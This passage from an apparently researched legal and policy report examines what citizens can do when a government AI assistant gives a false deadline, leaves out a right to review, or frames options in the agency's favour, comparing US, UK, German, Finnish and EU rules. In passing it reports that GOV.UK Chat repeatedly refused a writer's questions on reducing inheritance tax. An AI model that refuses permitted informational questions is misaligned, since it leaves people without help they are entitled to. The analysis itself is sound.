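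The 90-day answer does well on some of these tests because it was a definite number and she lost 900 euros by acting on it. But a person who types a question into a chat window labelled as offering information, not advice, will struggle to show that she asked for fully considered advice.

It is also not entirely clear which rules would apply. HMRC's *ADML1100* limits the tests to advice on a person's own case, which staff may give in writing, face to face or by phone. A different team handles misleading published guidance. A reply from GOV.UK Chat has features of both, since the assistant composes it for one person from published guidance. HMRC could also argue that it gave no advice, because the Government Digital Service runs the assistant.

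The consumer organisation Which? warns that people who act on a wrong answer from the assistant still owe the tax and may face a penalty. It thinks they are unlikely to avoid a penalty by blaming the assistant, because the app shows users repeated reminders to check the official guidance and links to it.

Going to court is awkward even for a citizen with a good case. Tax tribunals do not usually decide whether HMRC must stick to its guidance, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq, so the main remedy is judicial review in the High Court. Few people would start a High Court case over 900 euros. Winning would help her only for the past, because HMRC's *ADML2000* requires staff to apply the correct rule in future, normally from the day someone points out the error.

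### Germany: the position that correct advice would have produced

Under German social law, agencies have a duty to advise, so a citizen's claim need not rest on a statement the agency made. A court can ask what would have happened if the agency had done its duty. From this idea the Federal Social Court developed a remedy found in no statute, the *sozialrechtlicher Herstellungsanspruch*, or restoration claim. The citizen must show that an agency breached a duty to advise or inform her, that the breach disadvantaged her under social law, and that the agency can lawfully undo the disadvantage. She does not have to show fault.

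Courts have used the claim to treat late applications as if they had arrived on time. If the woman's benefit came under the social courts, they would probably do the same for her request on day 60, and the agency would have to carry out the review. She could then use her payslips to prove that she never owed the 900 euros, which the false deadline had prevented her from doing. She would not get the money straight away.

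The claim cannot change facts outside the agency's control. Richmond would probably have lost in Germany too, because no official could undo the year of overtime he had worked as a school bus driver. Back payments normally cover at most four years. The administrative and tax courts have also been reluctant to adopt the claim, so it protects pensioners much better than taxpayers.

When restoration is impossible or falls short, a citizen can sue the state for damages in the civil courts. The 2018 case about the disabled man whose mother never heard about his pension was such a suit. His losses went back about seven years, further than restoration would normally reach. But the state owes damages only if someone acting for it was at least careless. If the wrong answer came from a generative assistant, a court would presumably look at the people who chose it, tested it or handled complaints about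 it. If they had all been careful and the model still produced a false deadline, the suit for damages could fail while the restoration claim succeeded.

### Finland: a loss that the law rarely counts

In Finland, whether a citizen can get compensation depends first on the kind of loss. A public body must pay compensation if its carelessness injures someone or damages their property. If a citizen has lost only money, the law requires compensation only if the authority was exercising public power or there are especially weighty reasons. The Finnish Government explains in its bill on automated advice that the courts have generally not regarded advice as an exercise of public power, although some rulings have gone the other way.

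The law is unsettled on whether advice counts as an exercise of public power. The bill cites a 2009 Supreme Court judgment as an example of advice that did not, while the Finnish Parliamentary Ombudsman (2026), in a statement on the draft bill, cites the same judgment as an example of advice that did. Even when advice is an exercise of public power, an authority that met reasonable standards for the task does not have to pay damages. The lawmakers who wrote that limit in the 1970s thought it particularly important for advice.

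The Finnish Government points out that if an AI assistant's advice amounted to an exercise of public power, it would probably also be an automated decision of a kind that EU data protection law forbids without special legislation. Oddly, citizens would then have the best claim to damages when the assistant was probably prohibited from giving the advice.

In the Ombudsman's April 2026 statement, Deputy-Ombudsman Susanna Lindroos-Hovinheimo raised the more basic problem of what protection a person has if the AI's answer is wrong but no individual acted carelessly. The draft had hardly discussed remedies or damages. People cannot normally appeal against advice, because it is not a decision, so she expected the main route to be a complaint, either to a supervising authority or to the Ombudsman and the Chancellor of Justice. A complaint can establish that an agency behaved badly, but it does not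 give the woman an enforceable right to 900 euros.

The final bill does not change the liability rules. The Finnish Government argues that its new duties to check and monitor automated advice will prevent many errors, and that any reform of damages should cover the whole public sector. It refers to a working group's 2023 proposal for such a reform, which would make public bodies pay for financial losses caused by incorrect information they gave. That would help a citizen who was given a false deadline. It might also help one whose answer was correct but left out the review, depending on how broadly courts read "incorrect".

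Finland also protects legitimate expectations, and on this point the bill is more generous than British practice. The Finnish Government says people are entitled to expect correct advice from an authority, whatever technology it uses, even if they get used to chatbots making things up. The bill says that a legitimate expectation cannot rest on unlawful advice, but notes elsewhere that wrong advice has sometimes created one. It would deny protection for an invented answer that clearly contradicts the law, but accepts that some errors are too subtle for a citizen to notice. Stating a 30-day deadline as 90 days is probably such an error, since 90 days sounds normal.

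### No sentence to rely on

Suppose the assistant never mentioned the review, and the woman paid in instalments and heard about reviews from a neighbour six months later. She has lost the same 900 euros, but she has no false statement to show a judge. The assistant told her, "You can pay the full amount now or spread it over 24 months", which is true and does not clearly state that she has no other option.

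Omissions are a serious problem for a doctrine that depends on clear statements. Which? asked GOV.UK Chat about tax on rental income and got a mostly sound answer that did not explain that landlords cannot simply deduct mortgage interest. A landlord who deducts it will get a bill, but she cannot point to a statement telling her to deduct it. *Finding tax information on GOV.UK*, by the tax charity LITRG, acknowledges that people are in a more difficult position when official guidance leads them to do nothing, for example not to claim an expense. They then have no entry on a tax return to defend.

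The assistant's misleading first line about the winter fuel payment would probably fail the British test too. The line is clear and unambiguous, but the income condition further down qualifies it, and including that condition protects the government.

The American exception for Social Security does better because it defines misinformation to include incomplete and misleading information, judged by what the employee knew or should have known. In one example from the Social Security Administration's staff instructions, a caller says that a small monthly benefit barely supports the caller and a disabled daughter. The interviewer replies, correctly, that the benefit is too high for the caller to get extra help, but does not mention that the daughter might qualify. The agency treats this as misinformation. An omission counts only if the employee's duties included giving the missing information,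 so the remedy extends only as far as the duty to advise. The German restoration claim works the same way, and many of its typical cases are about what an agency failed to mention.

It is even harder to get a remedy for a slanted answer. In one case, an assistant told a woman in its last line that she could ask for a review, but described it as a slow procedure that might leave her owing the whole sum. Because she knew she could ask for a review, she would have to persuade a court that the answer's order and tone breached a duty, and that she would have chosen differently if it had been even-handed.

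Statistics may not help her with the second point. Suppose a trial finds that 20 people in 100 ask for a review after an even-handed reply, but only 10 in 100 do after the tilted one. Assuming the wording pushed nobody the other way, 80 of the 90 people who did not ask after the tilted reply would not have asked anyway, and the wording put off the other 10. Each of the 90 therefore has about one chance in nine of being someone whose mind the wording changed. A court asking whether the wording probably changed this woman's decision would have to answer no in all 90 cases, although it knows that 10 of those answers are wrong. A better remedy would be for the agency to reopen the deadline for all 90.

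These are the likely results for the woman in each country, setting aside any special rule on late appeals:

| Law her country has copied | False deadline | Review left out | Review framed as a risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Almost certainly no remedy | No remedy | No remedy |
| United Kingdom | Possible, but warnings weaken her case | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
| Germany (social courts) | Good prospects of a review | Good, if she asked about her options | Uncertain |
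| Finland | Uncertain; damages unlikely | Unlikely | Very unlikely |

Finland has one remedy that might cover biased answers from an AI assistant. A person who suffers discrimination by an authority can claim compensation for the discrimination itself, apart from any financial loss. If an assistant mentioned reviews to men more often than to women, a matched-pair test, which compares answers to questions that differ only in the user's gender, could be useful evidence.

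### Do disclaimers protect the agency?

Some disclaimers deny that there is any advice to rely on. GOV.UK tells people how to pay taxes and claim benefits, but its terms in 2021 stated, "We do not publish advice on GOV.UK." The terms did not promise that the content was accurate or complete, and they told readers to get professional advice before acting on it, as Taxation's *Help yourself* (2021) reports.

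American law can spare taxpayers a penalty if they followed wrong written advice that the IRS gave in reply to a specific written request. The IRS's Interactive Tax Assistant carries a notice that its answers are not advice of that kind, according to *Issues with Automated Guidance* (2021), a post on the tax law blog Procedurally Taxing. Answers from the telephone helpline do not protect people from penalties either.

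The legal effect of a disclaimer varies by country. In Britain it may defeat the citizen's claim, because a legitimate expectation requires an unqualified statement and a disclaimer is a qualification. In the United States the government would usually win even without a disclaimer. In Germany a disclaimer should not be able to cancel the agency's duty to advise, though the agency could use it to argue that the citizen should have asked a person.

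Private companies have less protection. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother's death. It told him he could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. He bought tickets, flew and then applied, but the airline refused because its policy did not allow claims after the journey. The chatbot's reply had linked to a page with the correct rule. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found that Air Canada had been careless and ordered it to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another.

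GOV.UK Chat asks its users to do just that. The tribunal's decision does not bind other courts, and the airline paid with its own money, not the taxpayer's. Still, it is strange that a passenger can rely on a chatbot's answer about a discount when a pensioner may not be able to rely on one about her pension.

Blank and Osofsky object that agencies invite people to rely on these tools and then disown the answers. An Interactive Tax Assistant user gets a reply that seems to be about her own case. If she follows it and it is wrong, she may owe a penalty as well as the tax. In *Automating Federal Agencies*, Blank and Osofsky add that the tools often don't make clear that users cannot rely on them, and that the officials in charge tended not to think of the answers as law.

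The result is also unequal, because someone who pays for an expert's opinion can often use it as a defence against a penalty, while someone who used the government's free tool cannot. In *Traps for the unwary*, Williamson (2018) makes a similar complaint about Britain, where a gap in official guidance may only annoy a professional adviser but can cause an unrepresented taxpayer to lose an entitlement or incur a penalty.

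### Would binding answers mean less advice?

Agencies can reasonably reply that they would give fewer answers if every mistake could cost them money. The US Supreme Court accepted this argument in *Richmond*, predicting "not more reliable advice, but less advice", and thought that people who couldn't afford private advice would lose the most. It also expected endless lawsuits over advice that officials had never given. In Finland, the State Treasury warned that the bill on automated advice might lead to more claims for damages.

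Agencies are already cautious, even without liability. GOV.UK Chat refused several times to tell a Which? writer how to reduce inheritance tax on an estate, however the writer phrased the question. An agency that had to pay for errors could extend such refusals to every question where the rules have exceptions, which are the questions people most need help with.

But the court did not base its prediction on any measurement, and some experience suggests otherwise. For more than 30 years, Social Security has had to correct claims lost through its own misinformation, and its staff still answer questions. German agencies have been subject to the restoration claim for even longer, but they cannot simply stop giving advice, because silence can also breach their duty. Liability is most likely to reduce advice where the agency is free to stop giving it.

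Some remedies cost less than full repayment. Procedurally Taxing describes a proposal by Blank and Osofsky to let people who reasonably relied on an automated answer avoid certain penalties. They would still pay the tax, so the Treasury would lose only those penalties. This would not help the woman with the letter, who faces no penalty but has lost a right. For her, the equivalent would be a rule that an agency must accept a late request for review when its own assistant gave the wrong deadline or didn't mention the review. If the review found that she did owe the 900 euros, the agency would have lost only the cost of conducting it.

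### Saving the conversation

All these remedies require proof of what the assistant told the citizen. For misinformation claims, the Social Security Administration prefers written evidence, such as a letter or its own record of a call, and will not accept a claimant's word alone. Records of what human advisers said are often missing, as the widows' files showed. An assistant could provide a much better record, since its answers are already in writing.

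Finland already requires authorities to let people save their exchange with an automated adviser, and the bill would keep this rule for generative assistants, whether the exchange is spoken or written. The Finnish Government's reason is that wrong advice may create a legitimate expectation. The bill does not specify how long the authority must keep its own copy.

In Britain, GOV.UK Chat shows users their past conversations for 90 days, and the government keeps the logs for 12 months, according to Which?. Tax disputes take longer. For example, someone who asks in May 2026 about income in the tax year ending in April 2027 has until 31 January 2028 to file an online return. By then, her conversation will have been gone from the app for well over a year and from the logs for about eight months. Even while the log exists, it may be hard to find because the government stores conversations separately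 from users' login identities.

LITRG advises people to keep a dated copy or screenshot of any official guidance they act on, partly because officials sometimes update pages without announcing it. The national web archive can often supply an old version of a page, but not a chatbot's reply to one person, because that reply was never published as a web page.

A citizen who keeps their own copy could forge it. Blank and Osofsky concede that people could also rerun an automated tool afterwards until it produced a convenient answer. A dated record that the agency keeps and the citizen can download would address both problems. It would also protect the agency when its assistant had in fact mentioned the review.

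To prove an omission, the woman needs her question, the facts she supplied and the complete reply, because nobody can tell from a single paragraph what else the assistant should have told her. Proving a tilt may require a screenshot, because a plain transcript of the reply that favoured instalments would leave out the payment-plan button below it.

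## Which rules now apply to government AI assistants?

Liability rules help people only after an assistant has misled them, but other rules govern what an agency must check before its assistant answers the public. Finland has had a rule of this kind since 2023, and its government wants to replace it. Sweden, Denmark and Norway have no general law specifically about automated advice, according to a survey of foreign law by the Finnish Government, although public bodies in all three use chatbots. In 2022, Estonia's government proposed a bill that would let people deal with an official instead of a chatbot, but it lapsed when the parliamentary term ended. Agencies in most countries therefore have to work out their duties from general administrative law and from AI rules written for other uses.

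### Finland's rule of 2023

Section 6 a of Finland's act on digital public services took effect in May 2023. It lets an authority give advice through a chatbot or voice bot if:

- the advice does not produce an official decision;
- the authority has checked in advance that the content is appropriate;
- the authority has checked in advance that the language is good;
- users know that they are exchanging messages with a machine;
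- users can continue with a human official;
- users can save the exchange.

The authority must also monitor the quality of the advice and name a person who is responsible for doing so.

The requirement to check content in advance rules out generative assistants, because they write each reply only after the user asks a question. Lawmakers excluded them deliberately, because they could not settle which official would be responsible for a mistake made by AI and wanted to see what the EU would do. Kela's chatbot complies because all its answers are prewritten.

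The rule gives citizens some protection against slanted answers, since an official has to read every text before it goes out and may notice that a reply about overpayments makes the review sound like a gamble. But it does not require the official to look for slant. An agency could carry out the check, find its own slanted answer appropriate and put it online, though this might breach the general duty of impartiality.

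Prewritten answers also have drawbacks. Finland's immigration service closed its chatbot Kamu in October 2024, after six years, because it no longer met customers' needs. In October 2025 the finance ministry asked 65 public organisations about their chatbots, and 15 sent substantive replies. Several saw no drawbacks, but others reported that the tools needed considerable upkeep and frustrated customers because they could answer few questions. The tax administration answered about 1.7 million phone calls in 2024 and Kela about 2.2 million, so even a modest shift to chatbots would save a lot of work. The Finnish Government openly wants this, and expects automation to soften the effect of spending cuts on customer service.

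### What the bill of 2026 would change

On 4 June 2026 the government presented bill HE 106/2026, which would let a generative assistant write its own answers. The authority would no longer check each answer in advance but would have to check the service as a whole, in several steps.

Before launch, the authority would have to define and carry out measures to ensure that the advice meets all the requirements of the law. It would also have to assess how likely the assistant is to give false information or make other substantive errors or omissions, and how these would affect people. It would have to assess possible discriminatory effects separately. After launch, the authority would have to keep monitoring whether the advice is lawful. If it found discrimination, or a fault that could endanger someone's legal protection, it would have to act without delay. It would have to document the main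 measures and name the people responsible for them. Those people could face criminal liability for neglecting their duties, even if they were public employees without the formal status of an official.

People would also have a right to contact a human for advice. This right is broader than the one in the 2023 rule because it covers the authority's whole service, not just conversations with the chatbot. The authority would not need to have an official ready to join the chat, so someone the chatbot hasn't helped may have to use the same phone queue as everyone else.

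In early December 2026 the 2023 rule still applies because the bill has not taken effect. If parliament passes the bill, the government wants it to take effect on 1 January 2027 or as soon as possible after that. Even then, the 2023 rule would continue to apply to existing chatbots until their owners made more than minor changes to them.

Suppose a Finnish agency ran the assistant that answered the woman with the overpayment letter. Under the bill, a false deadline would clearly be an error that the agency had to correct. A reply that left out the review should count too, because the Finnish word *puute* can mean a lack or a shortcoming, and failing to mention a remedy can endanger someone's legal protection. The explanatory notes give less support for this reading, since their example of a *puute* is advice that is not clear enough.

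The tilted reply is a harder case. The agency must ensure that the advice meets all legal requirements, which according to the notes include the principles of good administration, such as impartiality. A reply that pushed her towards instalments for the agency's benefit would therefore be unlawful. But the bill requires assessments only for substantive faults and discrimination. An agency could complete both without considering whether its assistant favours the agency, particularly if the assistant pushed everyone towards instalments equally.

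One of the government's own examples shows how easily this could happen. The notes describe a conversation about a tax or fee in which the assistant could tell the customer how much to pay and by when, how to request a payment arrangement, and what happens if the payment is late. It could then direct the customer to a form for postponing the due date. The example does not mention that the customer might contest the tax. The next example, about applications, does mention appeals, so the drafters had not forgotten them. The examples only illustrate what the technology can do, and designers do not have to follow them. But an assistant built exactly as the first example describes would give an answer close to the incomplete one about the overpayment.

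### The objections to the draft

The government received 75 statements on a draft of the bill between February and April 2026. Some authorities, including the City of Helsinki and the tax administration, thought the duties were suitably general. Critics wanted to know what the duties would require in practice.

Finland's justice ministry (Oikeusministeriö, 2026) called the proposal a fundamental change in the law. In its view, the proposal would give up the requirement of human control over official advice, because a machine would compose the answers independently. The proposal would also take a new, risk-based approach by accepting that official advice may be partly wrong.

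Deputy-Ombudsman Susanna Lindroos-Hovinheimo agreed that Finland needed a law on the subject, but her statement for the Finnish Parliamentary Ombudsman found the authority's duties under the draft law unclear. The draft required an authority to ensure the quality of the advice and manage risks to people's legal protection and equal treatment. She concluded from the explanatory notes that an authority might meet the duty to manage risks merely by choosing a technology it considered free of them. She also found it unclear how far the named official's liability would extend, for example when a wrong answer came from a mistake in source material that a colleague maintained.

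She made two more points that matter for equal treatment. With a generative assistant, the quality of the answer may depend more than before on how well people phrase the question and whether they use the right terms. And people who do not use the chatbot must get equally good advice by other means, which the draft did not address. If people reliably learned about the review from an assistant but not from the understaffed telephone service, those least comfortable with computers would be at a disadvantage.

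The University of Helsinki Legal Tech Lab found no concrete guarantees of quality in the draft, either technical or legal, so an agency buying an assistant would have no measurable standard to put in the contract. The Lab objected to dropping the requirement of good language and to what it considered weaker monitoring after launch. It also asked who would supervise the authorities' own quality control, beyond the liability of individual officials.

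The lab also defended a condition that the draft removed, which was that advice must not produce an official decision. If one online conversation starts with advice and ends with a decision, citizens may not know when they gained the legal protections that come with a decision, or whether the authority can use what they said earlier against them.

The final bill met some of these objections. The authority must now ensure that the advice is lawful, which is a firmer standard than quality and more useful for neutrality, because impartiality is a legal requirement. The assessments of likely faults and discrimination are more specific than a general duty to manage risks. The final bill also removed the draft's exception that let an authority not tell users they were talking to a machine if this was obvious. It refers to the separate rules on automated decisions, but does not restore the old condition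 in its original place. The government now acknowledges that errors may become harder to spot and may reach more people, which the draft had played down.

The requirement of good language did not return, but other Finnish law requires authorities to use clear and understandable language, and the assistant would have to comply. The bill still contains no measurable standard. An authority would choose its own tests, perhaps spot checks and customer feedback, and decide whether the results were good enough. It could leave the technical testing to a contractor but would have to study the results and draw its own conclusions. Internal auditors would be expected to include the assistant in their work, but no outsider would have to test it.

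### When advice counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation could apply to some omissions. It generally forbids decisions that a machine makes alone using personal data if they affect someone legally or in a similarly significant way. National law can allow such decisions if it adds safeguards. Finland allows them for formal administrative decisions but not for advice.

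The EU's Court of Justice read "decision" broadly in the *SCHUFA* case in December 2023. A German company calculated credit scores automatically, and banks nearly always refused loans to people with low scores. The court held that the score could be the decision, although the bank formally made the choice. Finland's deputy data protection ombudsman has reasoned similarly about software for selecting patients whose records a professional would examine more closely. The patients it passed over might have been subject to an automated decision, even though nobody had formally refused them anything.

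The Finnish Government accepts that advice could have the same effect. A person entitled to a benefit might decide not to apply for it because of what the assistant said, and the financial consequences could be serious. An authority must therefore work out before launch whether its assistant could make decisions of this kind, and design it so that it does not.

This is potentially the strongest rule against harmful omissions, because it forbids a whole type of service rather than just requiring the agency to correct faults. But its reach is uncertain. It applies only when the assistant uses personal data, so it normally wouldn't cover a general answer to an anonymous question. The effect must also be serious, and the citizen has usually made the final choice herself. The closest case would be an assistant that read the woman's file, concluded that a review was not worthwhile and so never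 mentioned it. The Deputy-Ombudsman expects the boundary to become clear only as the EU's Court of Justice decides more cases.

### The EU's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, applies to public authorities as well as companies. Its strictest provision relevant to steering is Article 5, which has banned certain manipulative uses of AI since February 2025. The ban covers techniques that work below a person's awareness and techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive. A system breaches it only if it significantly impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a choice they would not otherwise have made. The choice must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

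The University of Helsinki Legal Tech Lab considers the ban on manipulative techniques the least clear of the Act's prohibitions. The ban would rarely help a benefits claimant, as the overpayment case shows. The woman can read all three options in the tilted reply, so it is hard to argue that it influenced her below her awareness. If the model chose the wording by itself, a court would have to decide whether anyone or anything had been purposefully manipulative. And 900 euros may be a large sum to her but not significant harm in the legal sense.

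The ban on exploiting vulnerability fits slightly better, since many people who receive housing benefit are poor. It can apply without a hidden or deceptive technique, but the system must still exploit the claimant's situation and distort her behaviour in a way that causes significant harm. An agency would be at serious risk of breaching Article 5 if it instructed its assistant to frighten poor claimants out of asking for reviews, but probably not if the assistant merely listed the review last.

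### The duty to disclose a machine

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design conversational AI systems so that people learn they are dealing with AI by the start of the conversation. Under the Act's original timetable, this duty applies from August 2026. It does not apply where the use of AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and careful person. The Finnish Government concluded from the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 that this exception would probably never cover official advice. Finland's transport and communications agency enforces the duty there.

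Disclosure may make the woman more careful because she knows an AI is answering, but it doesn't show her which options the answer contains or whether somebody told the assistant to encourage repayment. Even the explicit warning in the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues had little effect, and a notice that reads only "you are talking to AI" reveals much less.

### Is a benefits adviser high-risk?

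The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems that it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists the uses that qualify, including public authorities' use of AI to assess whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. It also lists some uses in education, law enforcement and immigration, but generally not taxation. An assistant that advised on a 900-euro tax debt could therefore face lighter rules than one that advised on a 900-euro benefit overpayment, even if their replies were equally slanted.

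An assistant that explains the rules does not itself reclaim anything, so there is disagreement about whether it is high-risk. The Finnish Government's view is that an advisory system is not high-risk if it operates outside the listed areas. Even inside them, Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it performs only a preparatory or narrow procedural task. Advice might sometimes be such a task, depending on the subject, the level of detail, and what the authority later does with the information people provide.

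The University of Helsinki Legal Tech Lab disputed this reading when it commented on the draft. It accepted that most official advice services might not be high-risk, but was certain that some would be, either because of the area they operate in or because they profile people. A system in a listed area cannot use the exemption if it profiles people, so the lab's doubt that an assistant can tailor advice without profiling also affects whether the exemption is available. The final bill moved closer to the lab's position by stating that an assistant can be high-risk and naming benefits among the areas where this may happen.

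The main question is whether helping someone understand a benefit counts as part of deciding who gets it. If an agency assesses every application afresh and ignores the chat, the assistant seems to play no part in that decision. But if people who receive a discouraging reply never apply, the assistant has in effect screened them out before any official sees their case. In its reasoning about Article 22, the government recognises that advice can keep people from benefits they are entitled to, which makes its reading of the AI Act harder to defend.

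Under this classification, an assistant that could compare the woman's payslips with the agency's figures would be much more useful to her, but also much more likely to count as profiling. The agency could avoid the heavier duties by giving her only general information.

The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks throughout the system's life, control data quality, keep technical documentation and make sure the system records logs. An authority that builds the assistant itself, or puts it into service under its own name, can count as the provider. An authority that uses a high-risk system must arrange human oversight and assess the effects on fundamental rights before launch. The assessment must name the groups likely to be affected, the risks to them and what the authority will do if those risks materialise. It could well uncover steering if the assessor looks for it. For benefits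 systems, the provider normally checks its own compliance, without an outside auditor.

These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to delay them, and in April 2026 the University of Helsinki Legal Tech Lab expected the new date to be December 2027. Under the original Act, high-risk systems that public authorities already use have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

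| AI Act rule | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Bans on manipulation and exploiting vulnerability | Since February 2025 |
| Telling people that they are talking to AI | From August 2026, under the original timetable |
| Duties for high-risk uses such as deciding on benefits | Expected from December 2027 |
| Older high-risk systems in public use | By August 2030, under the original Act |

The lab suspected that Finland was timing its national law for January 2027 so that authorities could introduce as much AI as possible before the European requirements applied. It advised waiting until they did, because suppliers would by then have adapted their products and authorities could buy better ones. The government answers that the AI Act would not have been enough on its own. The Act regulates products on the EU's internal market and leaves most administrative work outside the high-risk class, while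 the Finnish constitution requires good administration everywhere. That is a good reason to have a national law, but it does not explain why the law has to take effect before the European requirements.

### American guidance on automated legal help

In June 2022, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, adopted Recommendation 2022-3 on automated legal guidance. The recommendation drew on a study by Blank and Osofsky. It is closely relevant to government AI assistants but is not binding.

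Under the recommendation, agencies should weigh the benefits of such tools against the danger of oversimplifying the law. Where the law is unsettled or depends heavily on the facts, the tool should make its limits clear. It should give people access to the underlying statutes, rules and decisions as far as practicable, and a way to reach a human if they have difficulty. Agencies should correct errors promptly, keep a public archive of earlier versions, and let users download a record of the exchange with the date and time. If an agency reserves the right to depart from its tool's answers, it should announce this prominently. It should also consider whether to spare someone a penalty if they relied on the tool in good faith.

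Following this recommendation closely would have helped the family with the swimming scholarship, because the tool would have had to reveal that the answer depended on the cancellation terms. It would do less for the woman with the overpayment letter, because the law on her review is settled and simple, and the tilted reply states it correctly. The recommendation calls for tools that are fair as well as accurate, but it has no specific test for an answer that favours the agency. It also predates ChatGPT's release by a few months, and its advice to publish a tool's questions and answers suits prepared text much better than replies a model composes one at a time.

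### What "unbiased AI" means in American procurement

President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its responses in favour of ideological dogmas; the order's main example is diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

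The Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, explained in a December 2025 memo how agencies should apply the order. Contracts for language models must require compliance with both principles. Agencies must obtain basic documentation from the vendor, such as its acceptable use policy and a description of the model, and users must have a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures.

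The order uses "neutrality" to mean neutrality between political opinions, and it mainly targets the company that makes the model. In administrative law, the neutrality duty falls mainly on the agency and concerns its relationship with the citizen it advises. A model can satisfy one and fail the other. Suppose a liberal and a conservative each ask about the same overpayment, and the assistant gives both a polite, nonpartisan reply that recommends instalments and mentions a review last. An examiner looking for political bias would find that it treated them identically, even though both received advice that served the agency.

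A model with a noticeable political slant in its answers about history might still explain a housing benefit review fairly.

The rules also leave a gap for the agency's own instructions. If officials write "encourage people to settle their debts online" into the system prompt, the vendor has not built in any judgment, and the sentence is hardly ideological dogma. The truth-seeking principle would help the woman more, since it should count against a false deadline. It is much less clear whether a truthful but incomplete answer also breaches that principle, because it does not require a model to list every option a citizen has.

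America.gov, which runs on purchased models, is the obvious place to apply these rules, but the dispute over its answers about the 2020 election shows their limits. The order covers political questions like this one, yet it gives the public no independent body to decide whether the first reply or the later refusal was the neutral one.

### British records and standards

Britain relies on government policy instead of a statute about automated advice. Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, central government departments have to publish a record of each algorithmic tool that deals directly with the public or significantly influences decisions about people. The record describes the tool's purpose, the data it uses, who is responsible for it, how people oversee it and which risks the department has identified. This can help outsiders decide what to test, but a department that had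 never considered steering could publish a complete record without mentioning it.

The Service Standard sets out 14 points for teams that build government services. Teams have to understand what users need, solve a whole problem for them, make the service simple to use and publish data on its performance. Assessors examine important services at several stages of development. The requirement to "solve a whole problem" might support the view that a reply about an overpayment should mention the review. But the standard was written for services in general, and a team could meet it with good figures on accuracy and satisfaction alone.

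### When the citizen asks ChatGPT

Most of these rules bind public bodies, so they do not help someone who takes an official letter to a general-purpose assistant. The American rules on unbiased AI cover systems the federal government buys, the British standards cover those the British government builds, and Finland's rule applies only to authorities. The EU's bans on manipulation and its disclosure duty also apply to companies. Developers of large models have separate EU duties, but these mostly concern documentation, copyright and severe risks, and do not require a company to explain housing benefit correctly.

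A recent EU decision about ChatGPT may matter more. Rajapinta's *Digipalvelusäädös alkaa suitsia tekoälypalveluita* (2026), a post on a Finnish researchers' blog, reports that the decision classes ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The decision requires changes by the end of 2026. Services in this class must assess each year whether they create systemic risks, for instance to fundamental rights or elections, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. They must also pay for a yearly audit by an independent firm.

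The audit checks whether the company meets its duties under that law. It does not score answers about benefits, and one slanted reply would not be a systemic risk. But if the assistant regularly discouraged people from using their legal rights, the company might have to treat this as a risk to fundamental rights, and the auditor could then ask how the company had responded.

### Which faults the rules reach

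The table shows how these rules relate to the three faults. "Indirectly" means that a rule could lead someone to find a fault it does not mention.

| Rule | False statements | Omission | Framing and nudging | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, rule of 2023 | Yes | Yes, if the official notices | Indirectly | Internal monitoring |
| Finland, bill of 2026 | Yes | Probably | Indirectly | Internal checks |
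| EU data protection, Article 22 | If the effect is serious | If the effect is serious | Uncertain | None specific to advice |
| EU AI Act, bans | Extreme cases | Extreme cases | Extreme cases | None |
| EU AI Act, disclosure | No | No | No | None |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Indirectly | Indirectly | Indirectly | Mostly self-assessment |
| US Recommendation 2022-3 | Yes, but voluntary | Partly, but voluntary | Indirectly | None |
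| US "unbiased AI" rules | Yes | Uncertain | Ideological slant only | Vendor documents |
| UK records and Service Standard | Indirectly | Indirectly | Indirectly | Service assessment |
| EU Digital Services Act, for ChatGPT | As a systemic risk | As a systemic risk | As a systemic risk | Yearly and independent |

The only rule here that requires regular audits by an independent firm applies to a private company, which neither pays the woman's benefit nor collects her debt. The agency that does both may check its own assistant, and no rule stops it from including steering in those checks. Under the Finnish bill, an authority could count how often its assistant mentions payment plans and how often it mentions reviews, and keep the results with the documents the bill would already require.

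## Should a government assistant be neutral or take the citizen's side?

An agency that checks its assistant for steering has to decide what a good answer would do for the citizen, and the rules leave much of that open. The assistant could only set out the options, or help people get everything the law allows. It could encourage what the legislature wants people to do, such as saving, working or paying on time. Or the agency could leave advice to someone with no financial stake. More than one of these approaches can satisfy the neutrality duty.

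An example from the invented country makes the differences easier to see. A man loses his job and asks the agency's assistant on 20 June whether he should claim jobseeker's benefit. It pays 600 euros a month, but he must apply for jobs every week and attend appointments, and he loses a month's payment if he misses one without good reason. He looks after his mother two days a week, and carers may ask for lighter conditions. He could also live on his savings instead of claiming.

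The date of the claim also affects how much he receives. The agency calculates the benefit in monthly periods starting on the day of the claim, and a full wage received during a period cancels that month's benefit. His last wage will arrive on 28 June. If he claims today, he gets nothing for the month to 19 July. If he waits until 29 June, his benefit starts that day and he gets 21 more days of it, worth 420 euros.

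### Set out the options and stop

The case for an assistant that only informs rests on respect for the person who has to live with the choice. In a 2010 essay quoted at length by Collins (2018) in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch argue that a government that considers its citizens capable of running their own lives should be reluctant to influence them except by rational persuasion, meaning facts and valid arguments.

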